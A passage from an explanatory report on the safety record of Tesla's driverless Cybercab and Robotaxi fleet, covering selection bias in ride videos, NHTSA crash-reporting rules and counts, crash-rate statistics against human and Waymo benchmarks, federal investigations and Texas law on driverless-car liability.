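| Share that passengers post | 50% | 0.1% |
| Videos per day | 5 | About 10 |

A third of the videos would then show a serious fault, although only 0.1% of the rides had one. Someone who judged the fleet by its videos would overestimate the fault rate more than 300-fold.

A growing robotaxi service can look more dangerous even as each ride becomes safer. If the company cut the fault rate to 1 in 5,000 while the fleet grew to 100,000 rides a day, each ride would be five times less likely to have a fault, but the number of faulty rides would double from 10 to 20 a day. The public would see twice as many alarming videos. For people who share the road with these cars, the total matters as well as the rate, because twice as many faulty rides means twice as many chances to be hit.

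One genuine video of a Cybercab crossing the line on red would still prove that its software can make that mistake, however many good rides went unfilmed. But videos can't show how often it happens, because that also depends on the total number of rides and the number of faults that went unrecorded.

Clarkson's ride is less selected than a viral video in one respect. He took it to write about it, so he would probably have written a column whether it went well or badly. The selection came mostly afterwards, when other outlets chose whether to repeat his story. Motor1, Al Bayan and others had good reason to report that a famous man had been trapped in a taxi, but would have had little reason to report that he had arrived on time. Other columnists may have taken pleasant rides that no foreign newspaper translated.

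Deciding which rides to count before knowing how they went keeps uneventful ones from being left out. Reuters took this approach to waiting times in Austin, where a reporter checked the app eight times a day for three weeks in April 2026 and recorded the uneventful results too. No car was available on 27% of the checks, and the wait was over 15 minutes about half the time.

Robotaxi Tracker comes fairly close to this on another question, how often rides have a safety monitor. Most of its data comes from users whose phones log their rides automatically, whether or not anything interesting happens. None of the 170 Austin rides it logged over two weeks in August had a monitor. If those rides were typical, the true share with a monitor was probably no more than about 2%. The Next Web disclosed that the site's creator, Ethan McKanna, had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team.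 Tesla publishes no such count of its own. The log doesn't record how well the cars drove.

A newspaper could do the same for red lights. If its reporters booked 400 Cybercab rides in advance, filmed every junction and saw no violations, they could conclude that the fault probably affected fewer than 1 ride in 100. At $20 each, the fare for the long trip to the Domain, the rides would cost $8,000.

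## Crash reports and mileage figures

Tesla has to report its driverless crashes to the US government, including those no passenger filmed. By the latest count, its taxis had crashed 24 times in roughly 2 million miles without a safety monitor, or about once every 83,000 miles. That rate could be several times worse or several times better than a human driver's, depending on which human crashes are counted.

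### What companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 to about 100 companies that make or run automated cars, requires the crash reports. The version now in force, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that touches nothing still counts as involved in a crash if its driving contributed to someone else's.

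A company must report a crash if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. The rules are stricter for driverless taxis than for owners' cars on supervised FSD.

| Result of the crash | Driverless taxi | Owner's car on supervised FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
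| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| No impact | No report | No report |

An allegation is enough to require a report, even if the company hasn't checked it. Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

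NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns data users that the order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. The agency decided in May not to start collecting mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says this is because the agency regards the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. Every published crash rate for Tesla's taxis therefore combines a crash count from NHTSA with a mileage figure from another source.

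### What Tesla withheld

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Tesla used to withhold the narratives, so the public could see what a Robotaxi had hit but not how the crash happened.

In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 crash narratives it had filed up to then, according to Electrek (2026). They showed that Tesla's remote operators had been driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025 an operator took over a car that would not move forward, turned left and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

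*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts three more such crashes since then. In all five reports, Tesla stated that its driving system was engaged, and in two it did not mark a remote operator as the driver. Anyone who read those two without the narratives would have blamed the software for a human's mistake, so Tesla's secrecy made its software look worse.

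Loynds (2026) notes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is inevitable, because a takeover without a collision would not produce a crash report. Without the total number of takeovers, nobody outside Tesla can work out how often its operators crash.

Redactions still hide details of crashes in owners' cars. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

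### Crashes so far

Motorhead counted 43 Robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's records from July 2025 to September 2026.

| | With a safety monitor | Without a safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 19 | 24 |
| Crashes with an injury | 2 | 1 |
| Crashes that sent someone to hospital | 1 | 1 |

The first crash without a monitor happened in May 2026, about four months after those rides began. Tesla had three such crashes a month through July, then nine in August and six in September. These totals could still change, because companies can file updates and NHTSA has been looking into whether Tesla reported some crashes late.

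Cybercabs have been involved in eight crashes, according to Loynds. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved cars with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. If Motorhead's count of 24 driverless crashes includes the four driverless Cybercab crashes, the other 20 involved Model Ys.

The driverless Cybercabs were all moving at about 5 mph or less when they crashed, according to Webtekno's Turkish report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Judging from Loynds's descriptions, one hit a pothole, one crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb, one was hit by another car in a parking lot, and one was rear-ended in traffic. The supervised cars had faster crashes, including a 53 mph collision with another car, for which Tesla listed the injuries as unknown.

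It is unclear whether a driverless Cybercab crash has sent anyone to hospital. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and a hospital visit, but doesn't make clear whether a supervisor was in the car. Webtekno reports that both Cybercab crashes with injuries happened at high speed with a test driver. Motorhead's count includes one driverless crash with a hospital visit, which fits Loynds's account better, but that car may have been a Model Y.

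### Miles driven and the crash rate

Tesla gave its most useful mileage figures on 22 July 2026. By then, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September but gives no source. The increase is plausible because Tesla had a little over 200 cars running without monitors in early September, and 200 cars would cover the difference in ten weeks if each drove about 115 miles a day.

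Although its origin is unknown, Motorhead's mileage figure is the best one for calculating a crash rate because it covers only driverless cars and ends in the same month as the crash count. The 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December are much less useful because they run two months past the last crash in the count and may include testing. Dividing them by 43 crashes gives a more favorable 233,000 miles per crash.

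With 24 crashes in 2 million miles, the rate is

$$\frac{24}{2{,}000{,}000} = 12 \text{ crashes per million miles},$$

or one every 83,000 miles.

Luck affects the count. A fleet whose long-run rate would produce 20 crashes over this distance might have 24, or 15. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly $k$ crashes when the expected number is $\mu$ is

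$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

The same 95% method as for Clarkson's single ride then gives these intervals:

| Crashes reported | Expected number compatible with that count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 24 | 15.4 to 35.7 |

For the driverless fleet, this means between 7.7 and 17.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 56,000 to 130,000 miles. The row for four crashes applies to the driverless Cybercabs, but their crash rate can't be calculated because nobody has published their mileage.

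The interval accounts for chance but not for an error in the mileage figure. If the 2 million miles include only trips with a paying passenger, they leave out the driving between trips, when a taxi can also crash. If the cars drove one empty mile for every two miles with a passenger, the total would be 3 million miles, and the rate would fall to one crash every 125,000 miles.

Motorhead's own numbers suggest that the driverless cars' mileage grew faster than their crashes, although the newsletter argues the opposite about Robotaxis overall. The driverless cars had nine crashes in roughly 380,000 miles by the end of July, or one every 42,000 miles. In August and September they had 15 in about 1.6 million miles, or one every 108,000. Crashes became more frequent because the cars drove much more. This comparison assumes that Tesla and Motorhead counted miles in the same way, which may not be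 true.

Cars with a monitor seem to do better, with 19 crashes against about 2.1 million paid miles by July, or one every 112,000 miles. However, those miles probably include Tesla's supervised Bay Area service. If Tesla classes that service as Level 2, it only has to report serious crashes there.

### Tesla's claims and the critics' calculations

Tesla called its Robotaxi record "impeccable" a few weeks before one of the taxis drove through plastic posts in Austin, an incident TechRadar reported. In July, Elluswamy said the taxis had driven 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents". Tesla also said other drivers had hit its stationary cars, according to Compton's (2026) *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

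By Motorhead's count, the driverless cars had crashed six times in May and June alone, so the claim holds only if none of those crashes was notable. According to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026), both crashes reported from mid-June to mid-July involved human drivers hitting a stopped or parked Tesla with no passengers aboard, so Tesla had a good case for that month, at least.

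But 380,000 miles would be too few to establish a good record even if there had been no crashes. With zero crashes, the upper limit on the expected number would be 3.7, or one every 103,000 miles. Most estimates for human drivers are better than that rate.

The critics' best-known calculation dates from February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared this with Tesla's own benchmark for human driving, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 3.5 crashes over the same distance, a quarter as many.

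Critics had to estimate the mileage by extrapolating from Tesla's figure of about 700,000 paid miles through November. The Truth About Cars pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in 14 Crashes in Eight Months* that their count also included a parked Robotaxi hit by a city bus. Still, the interval for 14 crashes runs from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, so luck alone does not explain the gap from Tesla's benchmark. A monitor was aboard for almost all of those miles and presumably prevented some crashes.

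Tesla separately claims that supervised FSD has a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. In June, Senator Markey wrote to NHTSA about "serious statistical problems" in the company's safety data (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The mix of roads complicates the comparison with human drivers. Motorhead notes that only 42% of supervised miles in Tesla's October report were off the highway, and highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Even a perfect comparison would not show how safe Cybercabs are, because it would cover only supervised cars.

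### Fault and the human benchmark

Tesla's defenders object that the crash count includes collisions other people caused. Suppose another driver hit the Tesla in half of the 24 crashes, as with the four driverless Cybercabs. The remaining 12 would amount to one crash every 167,000 miles, close to Tesla's benchmark for humans.

That comparison is unfair to human drivers, because it excludes crashes that somebody else caused from Tesla's figures but not from theirs. Tesla's figures were already missing some of these crashes, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report a minor bump from another vehicle.

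Fault is also hard to assign when a car behaves oddly. American drivers and insurers usually blame the car behind in a rear-end collision, but a taxi that brakes hard for no reason, as Clarkson says his did, helps cause one. The reports would show the impact and probably the speed, but readers could tell whether anything was in the road only if Tesla included enough detail in the narrative.

The choice of human benchmark makes an even bigger difference. TechSpot puts the human rate at one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one crash every 200,000 miles when adjusted for unreported crashes. A 2023 study of human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, by the University of Michigan, Virginia Tech and Cruise, found far fewer miles per crash. It counted every contact it could detect, including slight ones.

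| Human benchmark | Miles per human crash | Tesla's driverless crash rate (one per 83,000 miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 6 times as high |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 2.7 times as high |
| Crashes adjusted for under-reporting | 200,000 | 2.4 times as high |
| Any contact, San Francisco ride-hailing drivers | About 15,400 | About a fifth as high |

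The police-reported figure is the least suitable for this comparison. One of Tesla's reports describes contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph, which hardly any human driver would report to the police. But the San Francisco figure is too favorable to Tesla, because those drivers worked in a dense city and the study counted light knocks from other vehicles that Tesla doesn't have to report.

Tesla's driverless cars appear to have more minor crashes than an average driver on similar streets, perhaps two or three times as many, though a better benchmark could reverse that. The data are far too limited to judge the rate of serious crashes. One hospital visit in 2 million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 360,000 miles to one every 79 million. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so 2 million miles without a death is almost no evidence about the risk of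 fatal crashes.

### Waymo's safety studies

Waymo has a far longer record, with more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, according to The Standard. In September, the company said its rate of serious crashes was 95% lower than that of human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel against those of human drivers. They took the human figures from police records in the cities where Waymo operates and adjusted them for the areas where its cars drive most. They counted crashes by outcome, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's rate of crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death was 85% lower than the human rate.

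Counting outcomes such as airbag deployments avoids much of the trouble with Tesla's figures. Airbag deployment is unambiguous, and people are much more likely to report a crash to the police if it deploys an airbag than if it only scrapes a bumper. But Waymo's own staff wrote the paper and chose the benchmark. The human crash records also include drunk drivers and old cars, so a robotaxi that is safer than the average human driver may not be safer than a sober one in a new car.

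An independent estimate is lower but still favourable. In July the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less than humans, although Austin was apparently an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). The institute and Waymo probably counted different kinds of crash, which may explain most of the gap between 68% and 95%. In October, Archer's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (2026) reported on a study that found the largest advantage over human drivers in Phoenix.

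If Waymo's advantage varies this much between cities, it would be a mistake to assume another company's cars share it. Waymo's record is good evidence that a driverless taxi can be safer than a human driver, but it doesn't measure Tesla's safety. Tesla's cars have different sensors, different software and no comparable maps, and its remote staff sometimes drive them. Motorhead found no case of a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

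### Red lights without a collision

If Clarkson's ride went as he described, Tesla had no crash to report. NHTSA's crash data don't include a robotaxi running a red light, phantom braking or failing to let its passenger out, unless the car hits something or causes someone else to crash.

In May, NHTSA declined to require reports of near-misses because they would add to companies' work. It also declined to ask for the timing of traffic signals at crash scenes. The public record of a collision at a junction may therefore not show whether the light was red, unless the company mentions it in the narrative. NHTSA does use complaints and news reports to decide what to investigate, so Clarkson's column could come to its attention.

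Crash counts don't measure how often a fleet breaks traffic laws. If one red-light violation in 500 ended in a collision (an invented figure), a fleet could run 500 red lights and add only one crash to NHTSA's records, where it would be easy to miss among reports of potholes and parking-lot bumps.

No company or city is known to publish how often driverless cars break traffic laws per mile or per junction. An Austin police lieutenant told Reuters in May that Tesla had received no citations, but that count depends on officers seeing offences and being able to write tickets for them.

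Human red-light running is easier to measure, because researchers can watch a junction. In the 1990s the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety monitored five busy junctions in Fairfax, Virginia, before the city installed red-light cameras. On average, a driver ran a red light at each junction every 20 minutes. The figure is sound for those junctions, but it is old and isn't a rate per driver.

If 3,000 vehicles an hour passed through each junction, three violations an hour would mean roughly one for every 1,000 vehicles. A human driver with that rate would run a red light on about one ride in 100, assuming a short taxi ride passes ten signals. If each light were an independent chance, the driver would run two or more on only about one ride in 22,000. The real rate would be higher, because someone who runs one red light is more likely to run another. But if Clarkson's Cybercab really did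 run "a few" red lights, it drove far worse on that trip than a typical human would.

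## Federal investigations and Texas law

NHTSA can investigate a car that breaks traffic laws even if it doesn't hit anything. Since October 2025, it has been investigating Teslas that ran red lights, but those are privately owned cars using supervised FSD. No known federal inquiry concerns a Cybercab running a red light.

NHTSA can open an investigation without having found a defect. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects reports and questions the manufacturer. If the problem looks serious, it moves on to an engineering analysis, which can end in a recall. A Tesla recall often requires only a software update. NHTSA also opens audit queries to check whether a company has met a legal duty, such as reporting crashes on time.

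| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Reports or findings | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in poor visibility | October 2024, upgraded March 2026 | 3.2 million with supervised FSD | 9 crashes, 1 death | Tesla's last answers due 23 September 2026 |
| Late crash reports | August 2025 | Not a vehicle inquiry | Reports filed months after crashes | Still open in September 2026 |
| Red lights and wrong-way driving | October 2025 | 2.9 million with supervised FSD | 58 incidents, 14 crashes, 23 injuries at opening | Still open in September 2026 |
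| Cybercab certification | September 2026 | About 1,000 Cybercabs | No finding | Tesla answered confidentially by early November |
| Speeding in school zones (petition) | October 2026 | About 1,000 Robotaxis | 4 incidents, no crashes | Decision due about 21 January 2027 |

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

Drivers' complaints, crash reports and news stories prompted the red-light inquiry. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. None of the incidents was fatal. The inquiry covers every Tesla that has had supervised FSD or its earlier "Beta" version.

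| What the car did | Complaints | Crash reports | News reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, or misread or misdisplayed the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an oncoming lane or tried to go the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some drivers reported more than one of these faults. In all six reported red-light crashes, the Tesla ran the light and collided with other traffic. Four of the crashes caused injuries.

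In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red, so the software probably hadn't just missed the signal. It may have responded to a green light meant for another lane, or its network may have learned from human driving to move off when nearby cars do. But some drivers complained that the car's screen had shown the wrong signal, so the software probably misreads lights too.

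Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suggest that the problem might be repeatable. Coincidence is a poor explanation. The United States has roughly 300,000 junctions with traffic lights. If the 25 red-light reports were separate events scattered among them at random, the expected number of pairs at the same junction would be

$$\frac{25 \times 24}{2} \times \frac{1}{300{,}000} = 0.001.$$

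Some clustering of reports is expected, because busy junctions see more Teslas and one commuter could complain several times about the same light. Even so, something about the Joppa junction was probably causing software errors.

Tesla took action to fix the problem in Joppa, though NHTSA didn't describe the fix. Tesla might have corrected its map data or trained the network on video from that junction. Neither would guarantee that the cars could handle a similar layout elsewhere. Investigators could find the Joppa problem because they knew where it had happened. The reports of Clarkson's column don't name any junctions, so his ride would be harder to investigate.

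### Tesla's response to the red-light inquiry

Tesla did not immediately comment when the inquiry opened, but it updated FSD the same week, according to Carrier Management (2025). It isn't known whether the update was meant to fix the red-light problem.

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44. News of an investigation encourages people to complain, so the increase doesn't show that the cars were getting worse. That day the agency sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which asked for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include which signals the software had detected, whether it had read them correctly, whether its reading conflicted with map data and what it planned to do next.

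Those answers would show whether the software had misread the signal or had recorded a red light and planned to go anyway. NHTSA also asked for the monthly mileage on FSD, which it would need to calculate how often the violations happen. The incident count is not a useful measure of that rate, at 58 for 2.9 million cars, or one for every 50,000, because most drivers who brake in time never report it to the government.

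Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. The company asked for more time on some questions, noting that it was also answering two other large requests, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 February. Tesla had searched its files for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation and still had 8,313 records to check by hand. Tesla explained that the search also returned many unrelated records, so this figure is not a count of violations. On 4 March the agency granted another partial extension in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

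That memo is the latest known filing. Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, reported that the inquiry was still open in September. As far as is known, NHTSA has not announced a recall, an upgrade to an engineering analysis or a decision to close the case. It did ask Tesla to say whether it planned a recall for any fix it had made and, if not, to justify that decision.

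### How far the inquiry applies to Cybercabs

The inquiry supports one part of Clarkson's story, his report that the Cybercab ran a red light. It shows that Tesla's driving software has done this before, often enough and with serious enough results for a regulator to take an interest.

The inquiry can't establish what Clarkson's Cybercab did, because it excludes the Robotaxi fleet and the incidents listed when it opened happened long before the Cybercab entered service.

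NHTSA is also concentrating on whether supervised Teslas gave their owners enough warning to step in, because the owners are responsible for obeying the law. That question has little meaning for a car without a driver. If the agency found that drivers had plenty of time to brake but failed to, the finding would help Tesla in this case but wouldn't reassure a Cybercab passenger, who has no brake pedal. For a driverless car, the more important figure is how often the software tried to run a light, including the times a human stopped it.

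The supervised record could make the Cybercab look either worse or better than it is. Owners' cars drive all over the country, including through junctions Tesla has never studied, while Cybercabs stay within a few mapped areas where engineers can look for problems in advance. But alert owners prevent many violations, which may never appear in government files.

### Poor visibility and late crash reports

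The visibility inquiry has gone furthest. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. By the time the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the analysis, which concerns a system that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

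In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document's contents aren't public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed. But NHTSA is also asking for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it, which could reveal more about why Tesla dropped radar than years of public argument have.

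NHTSA also asked whether a newer way of processing camera data, which Tesla calls direct photon counting, would have helped in the nine crashes. Tesla has promoted it as a remedy for glare. Tesla's last answers were due on 23 September, after NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for one question.

This inquiry, too, covers only supervised cars, but the problem is harder to solve in a Cybercab. A supervised Tesla blinded by low sun can alert its driver to take over, while a Cybercab has to recognise the problem and slow down or stop by itself. Low sun is also one possible cause of the red lights on Clarkson's ride, though nobody has reported what the weather was like.

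In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query because Tesla had filed many crash reports late, some of them several months or more after the crash, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed. NHTSA is also checking whether any reports are still missing, so older counts of Tesla crashes may be too low.

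NHTSA also investigates individual crashes. In June 2026 it opened an investigation after a Model 3 hit a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed a resident, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The driver told deputies he had been using driver assistance, but his claim alone doesn't establish whether the system was on or caused the crash.

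### The Cybercab's certification

NHTSA is investigating Tesla's claim that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the purpose as examining "the process and technical data" behind the certification, and does not mention red lights, braking or any other driving fault. Condon and most other reporters described the investigation correctly, but Potter wrongly described it as a probe of the car's behaviour. NHTSA dated the document 3 September 2026, the day of the launch, and announced it the next day.

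Self-certification and an exemption differ mainly in timing. A company that certifies its own car as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) can start selling it at once, and NHTSA checks afterwards if it has doubts, whereas a company seeking an exemption has to make its case to the agency before selling the car.

Zoox first self-certified its taxi, which also has no steering wheel, and NHTSA opened an investigation, as Condon recounted. The company later petitioned for an exemption and received it in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Tesla launched the Cybercab two months later without an exemption. Seeking one would have delayed the launch and limited Tesla to 2,500 Cybercabs a year, far fewer than it hopes to build.

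On 10 September NHTSA followed the audit query with a Special Order, a legal demand that Tesla answer 21 requests under oath. Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million if it fails to answer fully and truthfully, according to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026). Those penalties are separate from the question of whether the certification was lawful.

DaSilva (2026) reported in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that Tesla says federal rules about manual controls don't apply to the Cybercab. The argument is reasonable for some rules. A standard for how a steering column must behave in a crash has nothing to regulate in a car without one. A rule that a mirror must give the driver a certain view is harder to apply when there is no driver.

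The brake rule is a much bigger problem for Tesla. As Rivers (2026) noted in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, federal standard 135 requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". The rule requires a pedal even in a car designed without one. In 2016 NHTSA told Google, whose self-driving car project became Waymo, that software could count as the driver under some standards, but the agency would not use interpretation to remove the foot-brake requirement.

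NHTSA has begun work on eight changes to its standards, including those for brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and says the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. If the brake-pedal rule already didn't apply to driverless cars, NHTSA would have less need to change it. Tesla could reply that the agency is only clarifying what the rule has always meant, but that is hard to reconcile with the rule's words "foot control".

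Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) says Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove obstacles to driverless vehicles and may differ mainly over how fast to do it. Tesla may be betting that NHTSA will change the rules before it enforces them. That could work commercially, but it would not make the original certification correct.

NHTSA also wants to know whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Some Cybercabs in testing have had a steering wheel and pedals, and NHTSA was careful to write that the taxis lack "permanently attached" controls. Rivers notes that if Tesla certified the car with a brake pedal and then removed the pedal, the company might have violated another federal rule, which forbids companies to disable required safety equipment.

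Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the order, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of Tesla's response is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Tesla also kept its answers private in July 2025, when NHTSA asked about the new Austin service, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Some of the material probably contains trade secrets, but it is hard to see why Tesla would need to hide its entire legal argument for selling a car without a brake pedal, particularly from passengers.

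NHTSA had not announced a decision by early December 2026. If it rejects the certification, Tesla might have to recall the cars, stop selling them or seek an exemption after all. Accepting it would not show that the Cybercab drives well, because no federal standard tests whether a car stops at a red light. The inquiry is more relevant to Clarkson's complaint that he could not intervene. The brake-pedal rule ensures that somebody inside the car can stop it, and nobody in Clarkson's car could do so directly.

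### A petition about speeding

One federal file does concern how driverless Teslas drive, and it includes Cybercabs. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, three from videos the petitioner linked to and one from a complaint, and no crashes. Potter's article came out a month after NHTSA opened this file, so he may have conflated the two.

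NHTSA is still deciding whether to investigate claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Federal rules give it 120 days from receiving a petition, and Lambert (2026) calculated in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that this period ends around 21 January 2027. The allegation is plausible, because Austin police noticed in 2025 that Tesla's taxis consistently drove 5 mph over the limit, and Tesla defended the practice. Keeping up with traffic is a weak defence near a school, where the limit is lower because children may run into the road. But the three videos don't establish whether Cybercabs speed in school zones too, or only Model Ys.

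The petition matters for Clarkson's story mainly as a precedent. Four incidents, none involving a crash, were enough for NHTSA to open a file on the driverless fleet 16 days after it received the petition. A few videos of Cybercabs running red lights, with dates and places, could presumably lead it to do the same.

### Who answers for a driverless car in Texas

Tesla began rides without a safety monitor in Austin in January 2026, four months before it needed the state's permission. The Texas legislature had passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025, but the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) then had to write the detailed rules. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless cars commercially, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

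EVMagz found Tesla Robotaxi, LLC on the state's list of authorised operators that same day. Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026) reported that Tesla had certified its own system as Level 4. Like the federal certification, this certification is largely a company's statement about its own product, and the state's authorisation is not evidence that an examiner has observed a Cybercab driving.

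The state does set conditions. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026), a company's cars must

- comply with Texas traffic law
- carry a recording device
- use a driving system that complies with federal law
- be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if the system fails, which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe.

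The required recording device may not settle what happened on Clarkson's ride, because Texas law defines it as something closer to an aircraft's black box. It may record speed, location and braking without recording the colour of a traffic light. If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab doesn't meet federal standards, the federal-law condition would give Texas grounds to reconsider whether the car should be on its roads, although the state might decide that the condition concerns only the software and not the missing pedal.

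Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of the driving system, not the passenger, as the operator when deciding whether a driverless car broke a traffic law, wherever that owner is. Senate Bill 2807 amended the same part of the state's transportation code, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis, but probably left this rule intact. Tesla would therefore be responsible if a Cybercab taxi ran a red light. Responsibility is less clear for the Cybercabs that Tesla is now selling to private buyers, because a person can own the car while Tesla still owns the software.

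The 2017 rule applies only to traffic offences, so if a Cybercab ran a light and injured somebody, a court would have to use the ordinary law of negligence and defective products to decide who should pay.

On this reading, police can cite Tesla, but doing so is more awkward than stopping a human driver because nobody in the car can accept the ticket and the company has no driving licence to lose. Texas also banned red-light cameras in 2019, so a citation generally requires an officer to see the offence or somebody to supply good evidence of it. The usual maximum fine is $200 plus court costs, which is trivial to Tesla, though it may matter to a cab driver.

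Repeated violations could have much more serious consequences for the company, because the 2025 law lets TxDMV suspend or revoke a company's authorisation if its cars endanger the public. It is unclear how many red-light violations would lead the department to act, or whether it would do so before somebody was hurt. TxDMV is not known to have suspended Tesla's authorisation.

Austin can do much less. State law bars cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, so the city council cannot, for example, limit Cybercabs to certain streets or withdraw their permission to operate. Police can enforce the same traffic laws that apply to other cars, and city officials can collect reports and pass them to the state or NHTSA.

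Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing them while children were getting on or off. In late 2025 the school district asked Waymo to stop driving during those hours, and Waymo declined. Waymo then recalled its software to fix the problem, but reports of illegal passing continued. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix worked, in an inquiry covering nearly 2,900 cars.

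The district had repeated recordings of the same offence but had to rely on the company and the federal government to act. A software recall did not resolve the matter. If NHTSA orders Tesla to fix its red-light problem, someone will need to check that the cars have stopped running red lights.

### How passengers can report a fault

A passenger can report a dangerous ride in several places, but if they tell only Tesla, the company decides what anyone else hears about it.

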